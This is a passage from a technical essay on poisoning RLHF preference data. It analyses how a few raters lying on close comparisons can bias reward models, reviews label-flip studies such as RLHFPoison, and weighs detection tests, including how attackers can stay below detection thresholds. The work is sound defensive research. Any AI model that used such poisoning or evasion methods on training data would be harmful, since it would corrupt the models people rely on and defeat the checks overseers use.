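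*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) provides some support from simulated noise. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, and the simulated raters made most of their mistakes when the two were about equally strong. The method was robust to these mistakes, but this is only indirect evidence because the noise affected the comparisons of strength, not the preferences themselves.

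Undirected noise can still tie a reward model's scores more closely to response length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. As the share of reversed labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. With half the labels reversed, which left no information about preferences in them, the model still tended to rank longer responses higher. Wu reversed labels on clear comparisons as well as close ones, so noise confined to near ties may not have this effect.

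### A small, consistent preference for length

The coin-flip argument fails when all the dishonest votes favour the same feature. Suppose each comparison pairs two equally helpful responses, one of them a unit longer than the other, where a unit might be 100 words. Honest raters don't care about length, so they split evenly. A share ε of all votes comes from attackers who always choose the longer response, which therefore gets (1 + ε)/2 of the votes. A reward model that follows the Bradley–Terry model will give length a weight of

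w = ln((1 + ε) / (1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, the longer response gets 55% of the votes and gains about 0.20 points per unit of length. With only honest votes, that gain would be close to zero. A larger dataset averages out random votes, but not votes that all favour length.

The reward model's accuracy on clear comparisons stays the same. A response that 90% of honest raters prefer scores 2.2 points higher than its rival, so a length weight of 0.20 could reverse the ranking only if the worse response were about 11 units longer. Few test comparisons would differ that much in length, so a developer who measured accuracy only on clear comparisons would find nothing wrong.

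However, one rater normally casts less than a tenth of the votes. For small ε, the weight on length is about 2ε. If MultiPref's 227 raters all cast equal numbers of votes, one attacker would cast 0.44% of them and give length a weight of about 0.009. Reaching a weight of 0.20 would take about 23 attackers. A lone selective attacker therefore does little damage unless they label far more than an equal share of the comparisons.

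### How the collector's rule changes the bias

Combining votes can make the length weight smaller or larger. The table uses the same equally helpful pairs, with three votes on each. A tenth of the votes, spread at random, come from attackers who favour length. Every rater has an estimated ability of 2.

| How the collector makes the label | Average label for the longer response | Fitted length weight |
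|---|---|---|
| One vote chosen at random | 0.550 | 0.20 |
| Share of the three votes | 0.550 | 0.20 |
| Majority of three | 0.575 | 0.30 |
| GLAD soft label, β fixed at 0.1 | 0.515 | 0.06 |
| GLAD soft label, original priors | 0.563 | 0.25 |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 0.646 | 0.60 |

Majority voting increases the bias because it turns a 55% share of the votes into a 57.5% share of the wins. GLAD's soft labels remove most of this bias, provided the model treats these comparisons as near toss-ups. With the original priors, GLAD gives the majority answer in a 2–1 vote an 85% chance of being right, so the soft labels have almost the same effect as hard ones.

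Keeping only unanimous comparisons triples the bias. Three people choosing at random agree a quarter of the time, so many ambiguous comparisons pass the filter. Among those that pass, unanimous votes for the longer response are 1.8 times as common as unanimous votes for the shorter one. The filter discards comparisons on which an honest rater contradicted the attacker and keeps those on which the raters agreed by chance.

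A collector can avoid this by identifying close comparisons without using the votes, perhaps from the text of the responses, and dropping all of them. The attackers' votes on them then have no effect. Some evidence also supports removing ambiguous data when there is no attack. In the simulations of *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), more ambiguous labels led to higher regret, which is the loss from acting on the fitted scores instead of the true ones.

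Removing too much data can also discard useful information. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed the comparisons that seemed to contribute least to a reward model's safety. Removing 4% raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, but removing more gave no further improvement. They attribute this to the loss of rare boundary cases that help the model generalize. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes removing the comparisons whose reversal could do the most damage, and finds that when attackers flip few labels, the lost information can matter more than the attack.

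### Why close comparisons are informative

Votes on close comparisons show how people trade one quality against another. If 98% of raters prefer a correct answer to a false one, their votes show that correctness matters but reveal little about how much length matters. Measuring the effect of length requires comparisons in which length could change the outcome.

Statisticians express this as the information that each comparison provides about a weight. For a model whose scores are weighted sums of features, this information is proportional to

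p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²,

where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. The equations in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* contain the same term for DPO. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.09 when 90% of raters agree and about 0.02 when 98% agree. So if the difference in length is the same, one toss-up provides as much information about the length weight as 13 comparisons on which 98% agree.

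Honest votes on clear comparisons can only partly correct a bias on close ones. Suppose that in 80 of every 100 comparisons, 98% of honest raters choose the better response, which is one unit longer half the time and one unit shorter the other half. The other 20 are toss-ups, on which attackers who favour length cast a tenth of the votes. The honest votes on the 80 clear comparisons are evidence that length doesn't matter, but they reduce its weight only from 0.20 to about 0.15. They would reduce it to 0.04 if every comparison were as informative as a toss-up.

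The collector therefore learns almost nothing about a rater's ability from a toss-up, but a great deal about what the reward model should value. Similarly, a false label on a disputed item lowers a rater's estimated ability far less than one on an easy item, but it can change the reward model's training just as much. Yang and colleagues prove that in a log-linear model trained with DPO, flipping a label changes the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model's weights, by an amount that depends on the difference between the two responses' features and not on how close the comparison is. The same holds for a reward model with a linear score, so if the responses differ in length by the same amount in both items, the two false labels change the gradient for the length weight equally.

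A disputed item is most useful to an attacker when the two responses are very different but their advantages balance. Two nearly identical greetings have almost the same features, so a false vote between them has little effect. The two answers about gold and silver necklaces differ greatly in length, so a vote for the longer one greatly changes the weight on length.

An attacker also doesn't need access to any particular comparison. In the model of Kusaka and colleagues, when training adjusts only the weights on fixed features, the effect of an attack depends on the sum of the feature differences it flips. Different sets of flips can therefore produce the same reward model. They found that attackers could save the most flips when the dataset was large relative to the number of features, because many comparisons then contain overlapping information. Flips on disputed items could in principle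 replace flips on clear ones if the disputed items differ in the right features.

### How optimization magnifies a small weight

When developers train a language model on these scores, they also keep it close to a reference model. As Kusaka and colleagues explain, the ideal trained model gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The response's score is r, and τ controls how closely the new model must follow the reference model. A small τ magnifies the effect of small differences in score.

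Suppose the reference model is equally likely to offer a religious or a secular condolence, and honest raters are evenly divided between them. Attackers who cast a tenth of the votes all choose the secular one, which gives it an advantage of 0.20 points. With τ = 0.1, the trained model offers the secular condolence 88% of the time. A lone attacker among 227 equally active raters would raise the secular condolence's share only from 50% to 52%.

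Optimization magnifies real majorities in the same way, so the model would be equally one-sided if 55% of people actually preferred the secular response. Actual training only approximates the formula, and the result depends heavily on τ. But the example shows why a developer can't judge the harm from the reward model's weights alone.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to a directional attack on close comparisons. In *RLHFPoison*, they flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset so that longer responses won. They flipped only comparisons where a reward model trained on clean data scored the two responses similarly, though closeness was not their only criterion. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model using a reward model trained on the poisoned dataset, and repeated the experiment without the restriction to close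 comparisons.

| Training labels | Average response length (tokens) | Reward model's safety accuracy | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, close comparisons only | 86 | 69.0% | 9.9% |
| 5% flipped, no such restriction | 116 | 65.8% | 16.7% |

When restricted to disputed comparisons, the attack made responses 36% longer on average but lowered safety accuracy by only about one percentage point. The poisoned reward model scored the longer response higher in 50% of test comparisons, up from 42% before the attack, so it still didn't favour length overall. This fits the argument that optimization can turn a modest change in scores into a large change in behaviour.

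Confining flips to close comparisons made the attack weaker, but it also did much less damage to safety, so a developer would be less likely to notice it. These attackers could choose from the whole dataset, and a lone rater would seldom control 5% of the labels.

More recent experiments have given conflicting results on whether reversing labels on close comparisons does more damage. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, choosing either the comparisons with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Reversing the small-margin labels nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the large-margin ones left it mostly intact. The pattern was the same in models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. In the smaller model, reversing the small-margin labels changed the preferred response on 40% of test comparisons, compared with 23% for the large-margin labels.

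Shi and colleagues found that flipping labels on large-margin comparisons severely damaged reward models. They flipped up to 5% of the labels in safety data and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The table gives their results for the smaller of their two models, which has about a billion parameters.

| Labels flipped | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
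| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, largest score gaps | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5%, strongest safety signal | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The most harmful flips here were on the comparisons that gave the model the clearest signal of what was safe, and the larger model showed much the same pattern. A rater who lied about those comparisons would be much easier to catch than an attacker who flipped only disputed ones.

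The two studies used different data and flipped different shares of it, so they don't directly contradict each other, but Wu's result is hard to explain. Reversing labels on true toss-ups should have no effect, so the small-margin labels in that experiment must have contained real information about preferences. Wu doesn't state which model produced the margins. If a low margin meant that this model preferred the rejected response, the reversals should have helped, judging by *RLTHF* (2025). That study reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that its own reward model disagreed with, and DPO then produced a better language model than it had with the original labels. Reversing 20% of the labels in a dataset of summaries gave a similar improvement. Wu's finding is therefore weak evidence that lies about disputed items are especially harmful.

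Other studies choose which comparisons to corrupt without regard to how close they are. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* flipped 30% of the 160,000 training labels in Stanford Human Preferences. It chose either the comparisons with the largest feature differences or those that would push the model toward a particular target. In the first case, removing the comparisons with the largest differences prevented most of the damage. The model's divergence from one trained on clean labels fell from 0.155 to 0.018. Comparisons with large feature differences may be close or clear, so this doesn't show which kind matters more. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) selected comparisons by topic so that the reward model would learn the wrong preferences on that topic.

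None of these experiments selects comparisons on which several honest raters disagreed, or limits the attacker to the items and votes of a few raters. A reward model's score gap is an imperfect substitute for disagreement among raters, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues found similar gaps on disputed and undisputed comparisons. The claim that a selective attacker could bias a reward model therefore depends mainly on the mathematics. *RLHFPoison* provides the closest experimental support.

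Yang and colleagues prove that the number of labels an attacker must flip to reach a target grows at least in proportion to how strongly the clean data pull the model away from that target. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who add their own comparisons instead of flipping labels. The number of comparisons these attackers need also depends on the existing dataset, in this case on its size. A few raters could shift a model's preferences on questions where people are nearly indifferent or evenly divided, but they couldn't make it prefer false answers to true ones.

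### Can training correct the lies?

Some training methods try to find flipped labels and correct them. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how well any such method could do with a single label per comparison. Suppose the method knows the true score gap d, and the label is equally likely to be honest or flipped. The lowest possible chance of misclassifying the label is

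1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

This is 2% for a gap of 4 points and 10% for a gap of 2.2, but 45% for a gap of 0.2, which is hardly better than guessing. Luo and colleagues also show that finding every flipped label requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For 40,000 comparisons, every gap would have to exceed about 10.6 points, which is not true of any real preference dataset.

Their own method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and reverses labels that the model's predictions strongly contradict. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, the resulting language model's win rate did not fall. But the method leaves a comparison at full weight if the model's prediction matches the label or contradicts it only mildly, so a lie about a close comparison would usually keep its full influence.

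*RLHFPoison* includes a cruder defence, which removes the 5% of examples that the reward model fits worst. With this filter, the attacked model's response was longer than the clean model's on 65% of prompts, down from 73%, but harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The worst-fitting examples are mostly those whose labels contradict a large score gap, so the filter is likely to miss flips on close comparisons and remove unusual honest labels instead.

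*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the probability of a flip depend on the comparison. Such a model could learn that flips are more common when two responses are close. Luo and colleagues point out that the model is reliable only if it describes the flipping process correctly. In the length example, the votes alone can't show whether a tenth of them are dishonest or whether honest raters slightly prefer longer responses. Under either explanation, the longer response is expected to get 55% of the votes, so telling them apart requires knowing who cast which vote.

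## Tests of a single rater

The selective attacker in the earlier example got 80 easy items right and 20 disputed ones wrong, and still received an estimated ability of about 2.5. That estimate reduces 100 votes to one number, but a collector can also examine the pattern of right and wrong answers.

### Improbable patterns of answers

Testing companies face a similar problem with examinees who copy answers or see the questions in advance. They use person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable someone's pattern of answers is for a person of that ability. One of the most popular is the standardized log-likelihood, l_z, which dates from 1985. The examiner adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers the person gave, subtracts the total expected at that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes this in a form that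 shows what each answer contributes:

l_z = Σ (X − P) × log(P / (1 − P)) / √( Σ P(1 − P) × [log(P / (1 − P))]² ).

X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the person's chance of being right. A typical record scores about 0. *Lz*, a short note on the statistic, gives the rule of thumb that a score below −2 could mean an unexpectedly poor fit and a score above 2 an unexpectedly good one.

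In GLAD, log(P / (1 − P)) is αβ. Suppose the attacker's ability, estimated from earlier work, is α = 2. Each easy item (β = 2) then has a weight of 4 and each disputed item (β = 0.1) a weight of 0.2. The attacker's 80 right answers add 5.8 to the numerator, the 20 lies subtract 2.2, and the denominator is 4.8, so l_z is about +0.7. This is an unremarkable fit, because the model predicts that raters will get easy items right and do badly on hard ones.

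Two related statistics, outfit and infit, do no better. *TopicResponse* (2016) explains that both summarize the squared differences between a person's answers and the model's predictions. Outfit divides each squared difference by its expected size and averages the results, which makes it sensitive to lucky guesses and careless slips. Infit gives more weight to items whose outcome is uncertain. Both should be close to 1 for a typical person.

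| Record | l_z | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 80 easy and 11 disputed right | +1.2 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Attacker: 80 easy and 0 disputed right | +0.7 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Honest, one slip: 79 easy and 11 disputed right | +0.4 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Honest, four slips: 76 easy and 11 disputed right | −2.1 | 2.40 | 1.39 |

Only the honest rater with four slips looks suspicious. Infit gives disputed items more weight, but it squares the differences between answers and predictions, which makes lies on those items hard to detect. When the chance of being right is 55%, a right answer differs from the prediction by 0.45 and a wrong one by 0.55, so the squared differences are close, at about 0.20 and 0.30.

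Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, found the same weakness in school tests. In their example, a right answer to a question the examinee had a 52% chance of getting right moved l_z by only 0.02. They also simulated cheating on 121-question tests by marking 36 of a below-average examinee's answers as correct. When the questions ranged from very easy to very hard, l_z caught 96% of the simulated cheaters. When no question was harder than average, it caught 1.3%, which is less than the 5% of honest examinees it would have flagged. Like wrong answers to disputed comparisons, extra right answers to easy questions aren't surprising.

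Researchers usually test person-fit statistics on response patterns opposite to a selective attacker's. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, simulated unmotivated examinees who guessed on the easiest questions and cheats who had seen the hardest ones. They chose these cases because both severely distort ability estimates. A selective attacker judges easy comparisons correctly and gets hard ones wrong, which barely changes the estimate.

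Gorney and colleagues also show that l_z can produce too many false alarms when there are few items, because its distribution has a long lower tail. In the 80-and-20 example, about 5% of honest raters with an ability of 2 would fall below −2, compared with about 2% if l_z followed a normal distribution.

### When the same votes set the ability

The attacker's +0.7 depends on an ability estimated from other work. If the collector fits α to the same 100 votes, l_z becomes useless under GLAD. Its numerator is α times the sum of β(X − P), and that sum is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to α. Fitting α without a prior sets this derivative to zero, so every rater, honest or not, gets an l_z of exactly 0.

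Psychologists correct for estimated abilities with a method by Tom Snijders, which Sinharay derives more simply. It reduces the denominator because the ability was estimated from the same answers. In GLAD it reduces the denominator to zero as well, so l_z can't test anything, because GLAD's estimate of α already uses all the information that l_z would.

Under the Rasch model, by contrast, a weak rater is weak on both easy and disputed items. Suppose a typical rater again has a 98% chance of being right on an easy item and a 55% chance on a disputed one. The attacker's 80 right answers out of 100 then imply a rater with a 94% chance on easy items and a 25% chance on disputed ones. Such a rater should miss about five easy items and get about five disputed ones right. Only about one in 8,000 records with 80 right answers would have every easy item right and every disputed item wrong. The attacker's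 corrected l_z is about +3.5, compared with +1.2 for an honest rater who gets all the easy items and 11 disputed ones right.

The attacker's record fits the Rasch model too well, which gives it a high l_z. Examiners would normally miss this because they usually look only for low values, though Armstrong and colleagues note that a two-sided test can help in some situations. A collector would have to check for high values too, and would still need the right answers to the disputed items.

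### Counting only the disputed items

A simpler test leaves out the easy items. A rater with an ability of 2 should get about 11 of the 20 disputed items right, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The attacker got none right, which is 4.9 standard deviations below the expected number. An honest rater of that ability would get none right about once in 8.6 million attempts.

The same lies barely affected l_z because they were confined to disputed items, and l_z weights an easy item 20 times as heavily as a disputed one.

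But the count is only as accurate as the answers the collector checks the votes against. If each comparison has one vote, that vote becomes the label, and the attacker scores 20 out of 20. The same happens with several votes per comparison if attackers have changed all 20 results. The attacker then scores about four standard deviations above the average honest rater, and the people who voted for the right answers score lower.

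Leaving out the rater's own vote prevents the automatic match but doesn't make the other votes much more informative. Suppose three honest raters with an ability of 2 judge each disputed item, and the collector treats their majority as the answer. That majority is right only 57% of the time. Another honest rater would agree with it on 51% of items, and an attacker who is always wrong would agree on 43%. The collector would need about 335 disputed items to detect that difference at three standard deviations.

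### How many items must an expert check?

A collector who wants to count errors on disputed items therefore needs someone trustworthy who can work out the correct answers. Ordinary gold items rarely supply such answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold items that look like ordinary comparisons but have highly certain answers. They reason that tastes differ, so a vote on an ordinary comparison is weak evidence of how much effort the rater made. In their experiments with raters recruited on Prolific, such gold items revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual survey check, an instruction to pick a particular answer.

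The test was meant to motivate careless raters with a bonus for passing. An attacker who targets only ambiguous comparisons answers the highly certain items honestly, and would therefore pass and collect the bonus.

On disputed items with expert answers, the number of checks depends on how far the rater's accuracy falls below one half. If the drop is δ, the shortfall reaches z standard deviations after about

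n = (z / 2δ)² items.

One half is a cautious standard, because a rater who only guesses on disputed items has done nothing dishonest. The table uses a threshold of three standard deviations (z = 3). With the 227 raters in MultiPref, this would wrongly flag an honest rater in about one dataset out of three or four, while a threshold of two would flag about five honest raters in every dataset.

| Rater's accuracy on disputed items | δ | Checks, if the expert is always right | Checks, if the expert is right 80% of the time |
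|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 9 | 25 |
| 16% | 0.34 | 20 | 55 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 225 | 625 |
| 45% | 0.05 | 900 | 2,500 |

Nine items are enough to detect a rater who is always wrong. Detecting the crafty adversary in the earlier example, who knew more than the other raters and was right on 16% of middling items, would take about 20. An attacker with an ability of 2 and no special knowledge is right 45% of the time even when trying to be wrong. Detecting this attacker would take 900 items, but they also do the least damage.

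The last column matters because experts make mistakes on hard items too. If an expert is right with probability e, the visible drop shrinks from δ to δ(2e − 1). The 71% agreement between experts on research reports is about what two independent judges would reach if each were right 82% of the time. Their accuracy on the disputed reports would be below that average.

With these numbers of items, the test catches only about half of such attackers, because the expected result lies right on the threshold. To catch 80% of raters with a δ of 0.1, an infallible expert would have to check about 365 disputed items instead of 225.

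Few raters judge that many. HelpSteer3-Preference collected three to five votes per comparison, which works out to an average of 19 to 31 votes per rater. If a fifth of the comparisons were disputed, a typical rater judged four to six disputed ones, too few to expose even someone who was always wrong. MultiPref's raters averaged about 184 votes each, or 37 disputed comparisons on the same assumption. That would be enough to catch a knowledgeable saboteur but not an ordinary one.

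Expert answers can't help detect an attacker when a comparison has no right answer. For example, an attacker who always chooses a secular condolence over a religious one makes no errors to count.

### A test of direction

A directional attack has to favour one kind of response consistently, which gives the collector a way to look for it. The collector can measure how often a rater chooses the longer response, or the more formal or more cautious one, and compare this with other raters' choices on similar comparisons. This test doesn't require knowing which response is better.

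Suppose a rater judges 200 disputed pairs and chooses the longer response in 140 of them, while other raters choose it half the time. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.1, so the rater's count is 5.7 standard deviations above expectation. The formula for expert checks applies here too, with δ as the difference between this rater's rate of choosing the longer response and the other raters' rate. A rater who chooses the longer response 70% of the time reaches three standard deviations after about 57 disputed pairs, and a rater who always chooses it gets there after nine.

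The test works best on disputed pairs, because votes on them provide the most information about how much length matters to a rater. The norm can differ from 50%, provided the collector estimates it from other people's votes. Han and colleagues compared simulated votes with real ones using total counts for items and raters, but the method works with any statistic, including how often a rater chose the longer of two closely matched responses.

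An attacker who expects this test can favour length less often. If raters normally choose the longer response in 50% of disputed pairs, an attacker who rates n such pairs can cast about 1.5√n extra votes for the longer response and stay within three standard deviations of the norm.

| Disputed pairs judged | Extra votes that stay within the limit | Share of votes for the longer response |
|---|---|---|
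| 50 | 11 | 71% |
| 200 | 21 | 61% |
| 800 | 42 | 55% |

An attacker who casts four times as many votes can bias only twice as many of them without exceeding the limit. The limit is therefore proportionally tightest for raters who cast many votes, who could do the most harm. In the earlier length example, casting a tenth of the votes and always choosing the longer response gave length a weight of 0.20. If one attacker cast that tenth in a dataset of 40,000 comparisons with one vote each, a fifth of them disputed, staying within the limit would reduce the weight to about 0.02.

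### Guessing what the attacker wants

These limits apply only to features the collector thinks to test. Length is an obvious choice and easy to measure, but a slant toward one company's products or one side of a local political dispute is neither obvious nor easy to measure. Such a slant might also affect only a few of a rater's comparisons, and the test needs at least nine votes on the subject even if the attacker is completely consistent.

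Testing more features catches more kinds of attack but also flags more honest raters. With 227 raters and 20 features, there are 4,540 tests. If all the raters were honest and shared the same norms, about 12 results would still lie more than three standard deviations from the norm in either direction. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations. The rater at 5.7 would still exceed it, but detecting someone who chooses the longer response 70% of the time would take about 121 disputed pairs instead of 57.

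### Honest raters with unusual tastes

A stricter threshold makes a test less likely to flag honest raters by chance, but it doesn't protect those who are flagged because of a real preference. Length is a common cause of disagreement in MultiPref, so some honest people evidently like longer answers more than others do.

The figure of 5.7 standard deviations assumes that every honest rater has the same 50% chance of choosing the longer response. Suppose instead that honest raters' long-run rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Chance variation over 200 pairs has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which brings the combined standard deviation to 10.6 points. A rater at 70% is then 1.9 standard deviations above average, and about seven of 227 honest raters would score at least that high. More votes would measure each rater's preference for longer responses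 more precisely, but would not show the reason for it.

The collector should compare a rater with the actual spread among raters, not just the spread expected by chance. This protects raters with ordinary differences in taste, but it also makes an attacker harder to detect.

Comparisons slightly clearer than toss-ups might help distinguish a rater who likes longer responses from one who attacks only ambiguous comparisons. A liking for length itself should raise the log-odds of choosing the longer response by about the same amount on every comparison. A rise from 50% to 70% on toss-ups is an increase of 0.85 in log-odds. On comparisons where only 10% of people choose the longer response, the same increase would raise the rate to 21%. An attacker who votes honestly whenever the better response is fairly clear would stay at 10%. Telling these two rates apart at three standard deviations takes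 about 130 such comparisons. Very clear comparisons don't help, because both raters would almost always choose the better response.

Even this test could flag an honest rater. Someone who picks the more detailed answer when in doubt uses length only to break ties, and would produce the same pattern as the attacker. Since the votes are the same, no analysis of them can separate the two. The collector would have to ask the rater for reasons or find evidence from outside the votes.

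Wrongly removing raters with unusual preferences also changes the data. If a collector drops everyone who often prefers longer responses, the reward model learns only from the remaining raters and puts too little weight on length. An unusual direction is therefore worth investigating, but it does not by itself justify deleting a rater's work.

### Baseball umpires and close calls

Baseball is unusually well suited to studying bias in close calls, because cameras record where each pitch went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball if it didn't. A batter is out after three strikes and advances to first base after four balls, but the number of strikes or balls so far should not affect the next call.

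Green and Daniels (2014) analysed over a million calls by 75 umpires in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?* For each location, they estimated how often the umpire called a strike in neutral situations and compared this with other situations. Umpires called strikes on more than 99% of pitches through the centre of the zone, and the count made no visible difference to obvious calls. But on pitches that they would normally call strikes half the time, umpires did so only 31% of the time when the batter already had two strikes, and 58% of the time when the count had three balls.

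The bias changed only about 1% of all calls, so it would be hard to see in an umpire's overall accuracy. Green and Daniels found it by giving the most weight to pitches whose normal chance of being a strike was close to 50%. Collectors could weight comparisons the same way when they test whether a rater's votes lean in one direction, using an estimate of how close each comparison is that doesn't depend on that rater's votes.

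The study also shows that a significant result doesn't prove dishonesty. With two strikes, the average umpire had to be 64% sure of a strike before calling it half the time, and even the least biased had to be 55% sure, so a direction test with enough data would flag every umpire in the study. The bias was stronger when umpires had to decide immediately, which suggests that it comes from snap judgment rather than a deliberate plan. A bias confined to close calls needn't be strategic either, because any constant shift in log-odds changes probabilities most near 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%.

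Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011), in *Strike Three*, tested whether umpires favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. They concluded that umpires did so mainly where they were under little scrutiny. Only some stadiums had cameras that checked the calls. According to *Caught Looking*, a Baseball Prospectus column on academic research about baseball, umpires without the cameras were 0.59 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the pitcher's race matched their own. The cameras lowered that probability by 1.07 points, which the column's figures show more than cancelled the effect.

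The percentages cover all called pitches, so they are evidence about scrutiny more than about close calls. But a judge who is biased only when no one is checking resembles a selective attacker, who is honest on the items a collector can check.

An effect this small would be almost impossible to find in one person. Detecting a shift of 0.59 points at three standard deviations would take about 225,000 calls by a single umpire, even if half of them involved pitchers of the umpire's own race. The umpires in the study by Green and Daniels averaged about 13,700 calls over three seasons, so this would take around 50 seasons. If the bias lies in close calls, a test confined to those calls needs far fewer. The shift of 19 points on borderline pitches with two strikes could be detected in about 250 borderline calls, half with two strikes and half in neutral situations.

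Other economists have disputed the racial result. Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2015), in *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, concluded that the evidence was "sensitive to specification and methodology". According to Baseball Prospectus, the result depended heavily on whether the model gave each umpire and pitcher a single baseline or separate baselines for stadiums with and without cameras. The two research teams also classified one umpire's race differently, and he had called about a tenth of the pitches judged by minority umpires. A later study, which Baseball Prospectus' *Moonshot* describes as having the largest sample to date, again reported bias against Black and Hispanic players. A collector with a few hundred votes from one rater should expect the results to depend at least as much on modelling choices.

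*The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls* (Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone, 2024) examined three million calls by 121 umpires and found that monitoring, training and feedback improved their skill over time. Before deciding whether to remove a rater, a collector could likewise show them which way their votes lean. An honest rater might correct the habit, but an attacker could use the same feedback to switch to a feature that the collector hasn't tested.

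## Raters who act together, and safeguards in collection

A collector who tests whether votes lean toward a particular feature has to guess which feature an attacker favours. Attackers who share an aim also vote alike, and the collector can look for this agreement without knowing the aim or the right answers. A damaging attack probably needs several accounts, since giving length a weight of 0.20 would take about 23 of MultiPref's 227 raters.

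### Matching votes on disputed items

Suppose honest raters are right 55% of the time on a disputed item and err independently. Then two of them agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, while two attackers who always vote to serve the same aim agree every time. Over 20 shared disputed items, an honest pair should match on about 10, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Matching on all 20 is 4.4 standard deviations above that expectation, and an honest pair would do so with a probability of about 1 in 860,000.

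Including easy items makes coordinated attackers harder to detect. Two honest raters who are 98% accurate agree on 96% of easy items, and so do two attackers who answer easy items honestly. If a pair shares 80 easy items and 20 disputed ones, and the collector counts matches on all 100, the attackers' agreement is only 3.6 standard deviations above expectation. Liu and colleagues found that disputed items make careless raters hard to detect, but these items make coordinated attackers easier to find, because honest raters vote almost randomly on them and so often disagree.

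But the collector doesn't know which pair to suspect, so every pair has to be checked, and a pool of 1,000 raters contains 499,500 pairs. If all the raters were honest and each pair shared 20 disputed items, there would be a 44% chance that at least one pair matched on all 20. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a threshold of about 5.2 standard deviations, or a perfect match on 24 items. In a pool of 227 raters, a perfect match on 20 items is enough to keep it within 5%.

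The test is much weaker against attackers who favor one kind of response but don't always choose it. If two attackers each independently choose the longer response 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of disputed pairs. Reaching 5.2 standard deviations would take about 1,200 shared pairs, whereas testing either rater for a preference for length would take far fewer.

Honest raters can also match because they share opinions. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told their raters to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. Two people with the same religious beliefs might agree on all 20 disputed items if every item were about religion. The collector should therefore use items that people dispute for different reasons, and treat a match as grounds for checking the accounts. Payment records could help with that check. Jagabathula and colleagues note that paying raters makes it harder for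 one person to run many false identities, because each account needs its own financial details.

### How many items do two raters share?

An item with v votes is shared by v(v − 1)/2 pairs of raters. Summing this over all items and dividing by the number of possible pairs gives the average overlap. The table gives this average for three preference datasets and for RTE, a set of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. The RTE counts come from *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020).

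| Dataset | Raters | Average items shared by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 164 | 2.7 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 2.4 |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues' survey dataset (prompts with ten raters) | 3,603 | 0.02 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | about 6,400 | 0.006 to 0.02 |

If a fifth of MultiPref's comparisons are disputed, a pair of raters shares about 0.5 disputed comparisons on average, which is far too few for the test. But some pairs can share enough to be useful even when the average is low. In RTE, only 9% of pairs shared any items, but those pairs shared about 30 each.

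A collector can create overlap by giving every rater the same 20 disputed comparisons, hidden among the ordinary work. With 227 raters, this takes 4,540 extra votes, an 11% increase for a dataset of 40,000 comparisons with one vote each. Someone who runs several accounts might notice the repeated items, but a larger set of common items would make the repeats less obvious.

Groups are easier to detect than pairs. Suppose 23 of MultiPref's 227 raters always voted together on disputed comparisons. Their 253 pairs would share about 124 disputed comparisons in total, counting each pair separately. There are about 2 × 10³¹ ways to choose 23 raters from the pool, but the chance that a given group of honest raters would never disagree on these comparisons is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁴. So the whole group would look suspicious even if no pair did. This assumes that honest votes are independent, and the collector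 would still have to find the group without checking every combination, which no computer can do.

### Estimating error rates when almost half the raters collude

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, use agreement between pairs to estimate each rater's error rate. Their method allows almost half the raters to have any error rate on any item and to collude perfectly. If two raters have average error rates ε₁ and ε₂, then

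P(agree) = 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + 2ε₁ε₂ + 2 × Cov(ε₁, ε₂).

The last term is the covariance of their error rates across items. It is positive if they tend to make mistakes on the same items and zero if one of them is equally likely to err on every item.

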